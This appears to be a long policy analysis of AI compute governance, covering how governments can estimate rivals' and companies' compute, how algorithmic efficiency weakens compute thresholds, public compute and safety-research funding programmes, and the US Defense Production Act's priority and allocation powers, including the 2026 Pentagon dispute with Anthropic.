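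Even computing power is an incomplete measure, because answering users' requests also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times. An official who followed only operations per second would have underestimated how many agents companies could run.

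Customs records help a government locate AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Smuggling and remote rental would both make the Chinese share understate the compute that Chinese developers can use.

Electricity provides a separate check on these counts. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment and substation, then use the average power per chip to estimate how many chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, multiplying each chip's rated power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Spread over 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 1.5 kilowatts each. At that average, a site drawing 150 megawatts would have about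 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would have about 86,000 if every chip were an H100, which draws 700 watts, and could have far more than 100,000 if it used the newest and most efficient chips.

Working out who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI from power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of large data centres. Each estimate combines research, training and inference, so a government cannot tell from it how large a training run the company has under way.

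### What compulsion would add

A government with legal powers could replace several of these estimates with records. Delivery records would correct the chip count, and job logs would show the size of each training run. Contracts for future chips would be the best evidence about next year's compute, because buyers commit money long before the chips arrive. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how Anthropic divides its compute, but disclosure is voluntary, so Anthropic chooses which figures to publish.

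A government might learn more from access to unreleased models than from any of these records. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models. 机器之心 reports that the newest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. That lead was larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Until then, outsiders who judged Anthropic by its released products had underestimated the company's capabilities.

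A government can compel records only from companies within its jurisdiction. American officials can demand them from Anthropic but not from Huawei. For foreign rivals, a government has to rely on its own intelligence and on the kind of evidence Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Public estimates also help officials check what domestic companies report. If a company reports half as many chips as outsiders have counted, officials have reason to ask questions.

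### How algorithmic progress weakens the link

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it cuts the operations needed by a factor of about six each year, faster than earlier studies had found. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. A developer could then reach it in 90 days with about 6,000 H100s instead of 37,000.

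The rate of efficiency improvement is very uncertain. The Reason Foundation's figure, a doubling every 16 months, equals 1.7 times a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each of those years, trained models using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year.

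| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Operations after one year | H100s for 90 days after one year | H100s for 90 days after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 22,000 | 13,000 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The test by Patel and Han probably understates progress at the frontier, because it used tiny models and leaves out companies' secret methods and everything that happens after pretraining. Model size matters because many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, one technique improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. This effect is a reason to doubt the 1,000-chip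 figure in the table, which assumes that gains measured in very large runs would carry over in full to a much smaller one. A follower would also have to learn the leaders' methods before it could benefit from them.

Growth in AI capability has already sped up while growth in chip sales slowed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That year, growth in new computing capacity slowed from about sixfold to 2.5-fold. The comparison is imperfect, since the total stock of chips kept growing and chips bought in 2023 were still going into service. But a forecaster who relied on chip sales alone would have expected capability to grow more slowly.

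### Kaplan's statement and what it changes

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the company's 2026 models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. An earlier hint came in March 2025, when the programmer Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

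Outside analysts have begun to correct their figures. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN's forum post on the disclosure and cut his guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. His first estimate relied on assumptions about the model's size, its number format and how intensively Anthropic used its chips, because the company had not published these details.

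Kaplan went further, according to 机器之心, arguing that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability and that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. If he is right, the legal thresholds for frontier models, which are based on the size of a single training run, will become a steadily worse guide to capability.

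It would also make agreements between countries harder to check. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal that would have made new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, some will go unwatched. Another reply concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since had cut the requirement to about 10²⁶. He also guessed that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has delayed to January 2027, might take 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would be much harder to hide.

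Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies use enormous amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Total compute over a year is therefore likely to be a better sign of who leads than the largest single run. Outsiders can also roughly estimate total compute, unlike the size of a run.

### Measuring capability more directly

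Pretraining loss reflects gains in efficiency that an operation count misses. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 using natural logarithms. Developers sometimes report loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss.

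On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures and proposed that developers use them to set common limits. Loss is available as soon as pretraining ends, before the company starts reinforcement learning. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

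The figures are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but the gap reflects differences in measurement at least as much as differences in model quality. A limit based on loss would be easy to evade. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a developer could change the last part of pretraining to make its loss look worse without harming the finished product. To lower its capability score, by contrast, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

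Capability tests measure something closer to what officials want to know, but they can be run only once a model exists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. Comparisons between companies can also mislead. For Kaplan's charts, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup but OpenAI's models in the publicly available version.

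METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest outside study of a developer so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They found that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

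Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

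Compute data would help to settle one dispute about the findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubled the amount of research labour and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. It would be twice as fast only if Anthropic also doubled its research compute, which it would have good reason to do. Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Records of how fast Anthropic's research compute grew would narrow the disagreement over AI's share, which capability scores alone cannot settle.

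### The missile gap

In late 1957 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The estimate was based largely on Soviet production capacity, because analysts had little evidence of how many missiles had been built. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August of that year, and by September 1961 intelligence officials had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still well above the true number of four.

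An official who assumes that a rival will put every chip it owns into one enormous model would make the same mistake. Better data on how the rival uses its chips would correct it, as the satellite photographs did for missiles.

Accurate figures can also make a race worse if they show that the rivals are close, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Chip counts show the United States far ahead of China, which should calm the race in that model, but a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency could let a well-informed follower close much of the gap without buying more chips. Pachocki acknowledged a commercial version of the problem when he published OpenAI's loss, writing that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged shared safety measures more urgent. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve, which also showed competitors that the company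 was holding back a stronger model than any it had released.

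## Directing compute to safety research, defensive uses and public projects

A government that knows roughly who has compute may decide that some people have too little. The mildest remedy is to pay for more, so that university researchers, small companies or safety projects can use chips they could not otherwise afford. Officials who set up such a programme have to choose how to obtain the compute, who may use it and on what conditions, and how to assess whether the programme helped.

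### Buying, renting, vouchers and donations

Buying a machine gives a government the most control but takes the longest. Britain plans to add a £750 million supercomputer to its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that researchers and small companies use free of charge. The first phase should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029/30 financial year, according to the *Expression of Interest* (2026) that the science department, DSIT, issued to find a host. Public machines also age quickly. Salmon (2026) notes in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that Isambard-AI in Bristol, the programme's best-known computer, fell from eleventh to fifteenth in a world ranking within a year.

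Governments can provide compute faster by renting it than by building their own. In July 2026 the British government offered small firms up to £400,000 each in cloud credit, gave them one week to apply and planned for the winners to start in August, according to its *Cloud access call* (2026).

Over several years, though, renting probably costs more per hour. An H100 rents for roughly $2 to $4 an hour, depending on the provider and contract length. At $3, £750 million (about $1 billion) would buy 333 million chip-hours. The planned supercomputer will draw up to 30 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the 1.5 kilowatts each that Epoch AI's figures imply. Running constantly for five years, they would supply about 880 million chip-hours. This comparison overstates the advantage of buying, because it leaves out electricity and staff and because those hours arrive years later,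 when the same chips will probably rent for less.

Computing vouchers let users choose their supplier. In March 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that at least 17 Chinese city governments had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. In 2025 Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for vouchers. A voucher helps only if a provider has suitable chips to rent, and US export controls have made the best chips scarce in China.

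The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) relies heavily on donations. The National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, counts more than 25 private partners, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. Donated compute costs taxpayers little, but the donors decide what to offer and when to stop. A government that wanted a dependable supply could set a quota requiring companies to reserve capacity.

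### Conditions and checks

The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), the largest British competition of the year, offered universities, companies and public bodies up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. Winners get compute but no money, and the awards carry conditions. A small company can receive free compute worth at most 70% of the cost of an early-stage project, or 45% of the cost of developing a product, and has to pay the rest. The government can also interrupt any project to make room for urgent national work, which would be hard to do with rented cloud time.

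Applicants review one another's proposals, in separate pools so that nobody's scores affect their own ranking. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and choose partly by lot among the strong ones. The lottery could also help an evaluator estimate what the compute contributed, by comparing the later results of equally good proposals that won and lost the draw. The cloud pilot planned a ballot if demand was too high, and its organisers expect unsuccessful applicants to answer surveys too.

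Present evidence on the benefits of public compute is limited. Salmon summarises an official evaluation in which about two-fifths of AIRR users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A survey of users cannot show how many would have achieved the same results without access. A companion study estimates that each pound of public spending on AI compute returns six pounds, but this estimate depends on the same unknown.

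### Five programmes compared

Public programmes differ greatly in size and in how they count it, so the table below gives the most telling figure for each.

| Programme | Scale | Who can use it | Safety and defensive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Over 800 projects since 2024 | Researchers and educators | "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was an early priority |
| UK AIRR | About 5,400 chips in Isambard-AI, plus the Zenith machine in Cambridge | Universities, small companies, public bodies | Defence was a priority in a 2025 call; AI safety is not one in the 2026 open call |
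| Europe's public supercomputers | About 24,000 chips in JUPITER, the largest | Researchers and companies in participating countries | No reserved share known |
| India's AI Mission | Over 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | About 0.2% of the original budget |
| Chinese vouchers | At least 17 cities by early 2024 | Mainly start-ups and small companies | No reserved share known |

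None of the five appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety or defensive work, but their budgets and lists of priorities suggest that it is small. When India's cabinet approved its mission in 2024, it gave about 20 crore rupees of the 10,372 crore total to "safe and trusted AI" and more than 4,500 crore to computing. The British open call favours fusion, medicine, materials, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A researcher who wanted to test whether AI systems deceive their users would have to fit the proposal under the last of these. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a smaller call in 2025, did include AI for defence and national security.

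Announced sums can also be far larger than committed ones. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres much larger than its existing public machines. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the total was committed when bidding opened. Europe's existing public machines are more certain. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers and that a second machine of its class is due in 2027.

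In 2023, a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress has not passed a law to establish NAIRR, although MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year. The National Science Foundation has set up a permanent operations centre in San Diego, so the programme has staff and a website, but it still has no guaranteed supply of chips.

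Officials need a reliable estimate of demand to decide how large a programme should be, but the British figures are hard to reconcile. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that users want 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and another that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute. If both were right, those programmes would supply at least 5 billion hours a year, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply if every chip ran all year. The 15% probably reflects who answered the survey, since Technopolis acknowledges that current users of national machines were likely to be overrepresented. The demand estimate is doubtful too, because even 33 billion hours would take 3.8 million H100s running constantly, nearly a quarter of the AI compute that Epoch AI estimates was in use worldwide at the end of 2025.

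### What 1,000 chips buy

A programme of 1,000 rented H100s running all year is large by the standards of academic research:

1,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million chip-hours

This costs about $26 million at $3 an hour, or $17.5 million to $35 million at $2 to $4 an hour. It would cover six of the largest awards in the British open call, or 175 of the smallest. A single training run that used all of it at 35% of peak speed would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

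A public programme that supplies 8.76 million chip-hours is tiny by the standards of a frontier developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million chips running by the end of that year. One million chips could supply those chip-hours in under nine hours, even if each were only as fast as an H100, and could match a year of Isambard-AI in about two days. Public programmes of this size cannot compete in building frontier models, so officials do better to look for work that needs hundreds of chips and that companies neglect.

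### Compute for AI safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would study how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised 20%.

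OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its compute on safety work was always weaker than it sounded, because it covered only the compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's fleet grew 2.5-fold a year after that, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 1.3% of the fleet three years later. OpenAI also never published a definition of safety work or a schedule, so outsiders could not have checked its progress.

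Public grants for safety are far smaller. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads with governments, companies and charities, has given about £27 million to 60 projects. The institute chose them from more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant is £450,000 (about $600,000), which would rent about 23 H100s for a year at $3 per chip-hour, with nothing left for salaries. Some teams also receive donated compute, including part of £5 million in Amazon cloud credits (Tech.eu, *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025).

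The funding is also irregular. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said its next round would open in the summer. The programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A laboratory can't easily hire a researcher when the next round may not happen. Safety teams inside the large companies probably use much more compute than all these grants provide, but those teams depend on their employers' priorities, as OpenAI's did.

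### Protective technology first

Differential technological development is the idea that protective technologies should arrive before the dangers they guard against. It gives a reason to favour such work over AI research in general. Sandbrink and colleagues name three kinds of protective technology that a funder could speed up, even when nobody can stop the dangerous ones. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to go wrong, defensive technologies limit the harm when someone misuses it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger.

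Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, and at some point the hardware will be too ordinary for any government to monitor. Sastry and colleagues conclude that society should use its large, governable clusters to prepare defences before that happens. Their conclusion depends on funders being able to tell in advance which technology will protect people, and on somebody deploying it in time.

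Cyber defence partly meets both conditions. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before they release it.

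But a system that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The finalists published their systems, so attackers could download them too. Attackers may also compare the old and new versions of a repaired program to see what changed, which can reveal the flaw. Whether the work counts as defence depends mostly on who learns of the flaw first and how quickly users install the fix. A programme could therefore give compute only to people who maintain the software, require them to report flaws privately, and pay for testing and distributing repairs as well as for finding flaws.

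In biosecurity, whether a project is defensive depends on the question the researcher asks. A model that spots unusual genetic sequences in sewage can warn of an outbreak and would help an attacker very little. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape the immune system would help vaccine designers prepare for future strains, but an attacker could use it to choose which strain to make. Withholding the second model from the public reduces the danger but also keeps it from many vaccine researchers. Officials could fund detection projects first, since they are easy to classify as defensive, and review prediction projects one by one.

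AI safety has a milder version of the same problem. One Alignment Project grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are developing a training method with more predictable results. Their team will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, developers will want it, including those who care little about safety.

### Compute or cash

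Most economists would ask why a government should give researchers compute rather than cash. A cash grant lets recipients buy whatever they lack most, whether compute, data or another engineer. Compute is worth less to them than its price if they would have spent the money on something else.

There are good reasons to give research teams compute instead of money. Universities and charities often lose when they bid against rich companies for scarce chips, and a government can get better terms by buying in bulk. A funder who wants a particular kind of work may also prefer a gift that is hard to spend on anything else, and whoever runs the machine can see how much of it each project uses. These reasons support subsidised compute for teams that already have people and ideas, but not for teams that have neither.

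Skilled staff may limit projects more than compute does. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 report, more of them wanted to spend extra money on people than on compute. That survey is old, and experiments have grown much larger since. The British cloud pilot lends engineers to projects that need them. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, goes further by offering a mix of cash, compute credits and expert help to suit each project. This is probably the best design, because the funder can respond to whichever shortage a team has.

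Displacement is a harder problem, because a company may use free compute in place of compute it would have bought. Suppose a firm receives £400,000 of credits and cuts its own spending on chips by £240,000. The programme then adds only £160,000 of compute, and each extra hour costs the taxpayer two and a half times the market price. The cloud pilot's assessors score "additionality", meaning the difference that support would make. But if too many firms apply, the assessors must filter applications by national benefit and deliverability and then hold a ballot, so they no longer test for displacement when demand is highest. The open call favours applicants who have used such chips before, some of whom could probably have paid for the compute themselves.

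Free compute can also support dangerous research. The largest award in the British open call, 1.4 million chip-hours, would allow about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 35% of an H100's peak speed. That is about 18 times the level at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained on biological sequences. Engineering biology is one of the call's priorities, though most projects in that field would be harmless. Assessors score how applicants will manage ethical questions, but this is one of four criteria, so a strong proposal might do well despite a weak answer. It would be safer to send any large biological training run to a separate review that can reject it.

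### A joint international project

Several countries could also pool their money in one laboratory, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income and share machines that few of them could afford alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the gigafactories to a CERN for AI in 2025, but they would be separate sites, and private investors who expect a return would provide most of the money.

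The main objection to a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN is that CERN works because its results are of little use to armies or companies. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. A joint laboratory that published its frontier models would give any dangerous capabilities to everyone. One that kept them secret would have to guard them from its own members, each of which would have a reason to copy the model and continue the work at home. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium tries to solve this second problem by making the joint laboratory the only lawful developer of the most advanced AI. That would require the leading countries to close their own companies' projects, and it would give great power to whoever controlled the laboratory.

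Countries could share a smaller cluster for testing models, detecting outbreaks and finding flaws in widely used software, where each member gains when the others are also protected. This would avoid much of the difficulty of a joint frontier project, because members would not have to trust one another with a frontier model, and a member that left would take little of military value with it. But it would not stop members from racing one another to develop AI elsewhere, and they would still need to report software flaws privately, as in any national programme.

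## Priority orders, quotas and reserves for computing power

A government that buys chips for public projects normally waits behind customers who ordered earlier. During a shortage, some governments can use emergency laws to have their orders filled first. The best known is the US Defense Production Act, which expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Legislators and researchers have also proposed giving all domestic buyers the right to buy chips first, capping chip production, or having a government buy new chips and release them slowly.

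### How a priority order works

Title I of the U.S. Congress's *Defense Production Act of 1950* lets the President require companies to accept certain orders and fill them ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities among users. Presidents have delegated both powers to government departments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for most industrial goods.

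Before using the priority power, officials must conclude that the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. If the President uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material to civilians, he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt the civilian market. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, describes these findings more broadly, as a requirement for using the priority power. One order for 20,000 chips probably would not need them, but rationing a chip designer's whole output would.

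The Act's definition of "national defence" extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. Compute for finding flaws in the software that runs power stations would probably qualify, while compute for general academic research would be harder to justify.

An order under the priority power is called a rated order. It works in four steps:

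1. An authorised agency sends the supplier an order that carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the priority rules apply.
2. The supplier must accept, with a few exceptions. It may refuse if the buyer rejects its usual terms or wants something it does not supply. If it cannot meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
3. The supplier moves other customers back only if it cannot meet the date in any other way.
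4. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so that the priority passes down the supply chain.

The federal procurement rule *Subpart 11.6* describes two ratings, DX and DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, which go ahead of unrated orders. The Defense Department keeps DX for a few top programmes, such as nuclear missiles. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016).

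A supplier that delays a customer's chips to comply with a rated order does not owe that customer damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A federal appeals court applied this protection in 1976, after Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners delayed by military production for the Vietnam War. The protection covers only delays that result from compliance, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that it does not oblige the government to reimburse a supplier's losses. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one.

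Anyone who wilfully refuses a rated order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a chip company, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

The priority power is weakest at the main bottleneck in AI chip supply. Nvidia would have to pass a rating on to its suppliers, but US law cannot oblige a factory in Taiwan to honour it. The power does cover TSMC's plants in Arizona and chips that American companies already have on order. A priority order therefore mostly changes who gets the next chips, and does little to increase how many TSMC makes.

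### A worked example: 20,000 chips from a sold-out supplier

Suppose a US supplier has sold all 100,000 chips it will deliver this quarter. The following quarters are fully booked too, but the supplier can produce 10,000 more chips a quarter starting next quarter. An agency places a DO order for 20,000 chips, due by the end of this quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the agency pays $500 million.

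The other customers get 80,000 chips this quarter instead of 100,000. The extra output replaces 10,000 of the missing chips in each of the next two quarters. The rules do not specify which unrated customers must wait, so the supplier chooses.

| Supplier's choice | Who waits | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Cut every order by a fifth | All of this quarter's customers | 80% of each order arrives on time, and the rest up to six months late |
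| Postpone one customer's 20,000 chips | That customer | Its whole order arrives over the following six months |
| Keep everyone in sequence | The last customers this quarter, and those booked for the next two | Less than three weeks each |

The total loss is about the same in every case, because customers are short of the equivalent of 20,000 chips for three months. At a rental price of $3 an hour:

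20,000 chips × 2,184 hours × $3 ≈ $131 million

The real loss would be somewhat lower for customers who pay on delivery and save on electricity while they wait, but it could be much higher for a start-up that has to postpone its only product. The agency pays the normal price and the supplier earns the same revenue, so the displaced customers bear nearly all of the cost, and nobody has to compensate them. A supplier that wanted to keep its largest customers happy would probably make smaller ones wait.

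If 90,000 of the 100,000 chips were already going to DO customers, a new DO order could displace only the 10,000 unrated chips, and the supplier would have to offer the new customer a later date for the rest of its order. A DX order could displace all 100,000.

The delivery date matters even more. If the agency could wait six months, the supplier could fill the order entirely from its extra output, and nobody would wait longer than planned. An official who wants to limit delays for other users should therefore request delivery on the latest date the project can accept.

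### Allocation and the problem of rented compute

The allocation power lets officials do more than move one buyer up the queue. BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, so BIS could tell a cloud provider to keep a tenth of its chips free. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, for example to make fewer graphics cards for games. An allotment limits how much anyone may use for a stated purpose, so in principle officials could limit how many chips a developer uses for training.

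The US government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used the Defense Production Act's allocation power since, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that officials might do better to keep this power for an emergency.

The Act covers materials, services and facilities, and the legal limits depend partly on which of these the government is taking. A chip is clearly a material, because the definition includes components and products. A data centre is a facility, because that word covers nearly every kind of building. Renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre does not fit neatly under one heading:

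- It looks like a service, which the Act defines as any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource.
- It could count as a facility, since that definition includes services relating to the use of a building.
- It could even count as a material, since that definition includes services ancillary to the use of a product.

The choice matters because several safeguards cover only some of the categories. The scarcity findings apply to the distribution of a "material", as does the rule that small businesses should get a fair share of whatever the President allocates. The ban on charging more covers every order with a priority rating, but for allocations it covers only materials and facilities. If rented compute is purely a service, the President could arguably ration it without finding it scarce or reserving a share for start-ups. A start-up that lost its cloud capacity would argue that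 renting chips is the modern way of distributing them. No court appears to have decided the question. Congress could settle it by adding computing capacity to the definitions and applying the same safeguards to all three categories.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government does not appear to have used Title I to take chips or cloud capacity from an AI company, but it has threatened to use it to get access to a model on the government's terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, and officials gave the company until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by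 Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to invoke the Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that the answer depends on what the government demanded. It could probably have required faster access to the service that Anthropic already sold, since agencies regularly use rated orders for software. Whether it could have required Anthropic to remove the contract's restrictions is less clear. The government could argue that Claude is the same product with or without them, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power somewhat favours the government on this question.

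Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because the retrained model looks like a new product. The rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can override this. Courts also tend to reject claims of sweeping power based on ambiguous wording, and Anthropic could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech.

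None of these arguments reached a court as a dispute over the Act. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban it across the government. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the other that it was a danger.

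The threat may still have affected the law's future. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A company that fears losing control of its product may also be slower to sell to the government.

### Short extensions and a proposed reform

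Since 2025, Congress has renewed the Act through a series of short extensions. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and again to 30 September. The latest extension, a clause in the September stopgap budget, moves the expiry date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026).

Congress will probably pass another stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the administration has suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats want a date in February. A new stopgap would keep the Act in force only if it included a similar clause. If the Act lapsed, agencies would lose most of their Title I powers, although older military procurement laws would still let the armed forces give some orders priority. The supplier's protection from damages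 has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the President's power to demand information would last for two more years.

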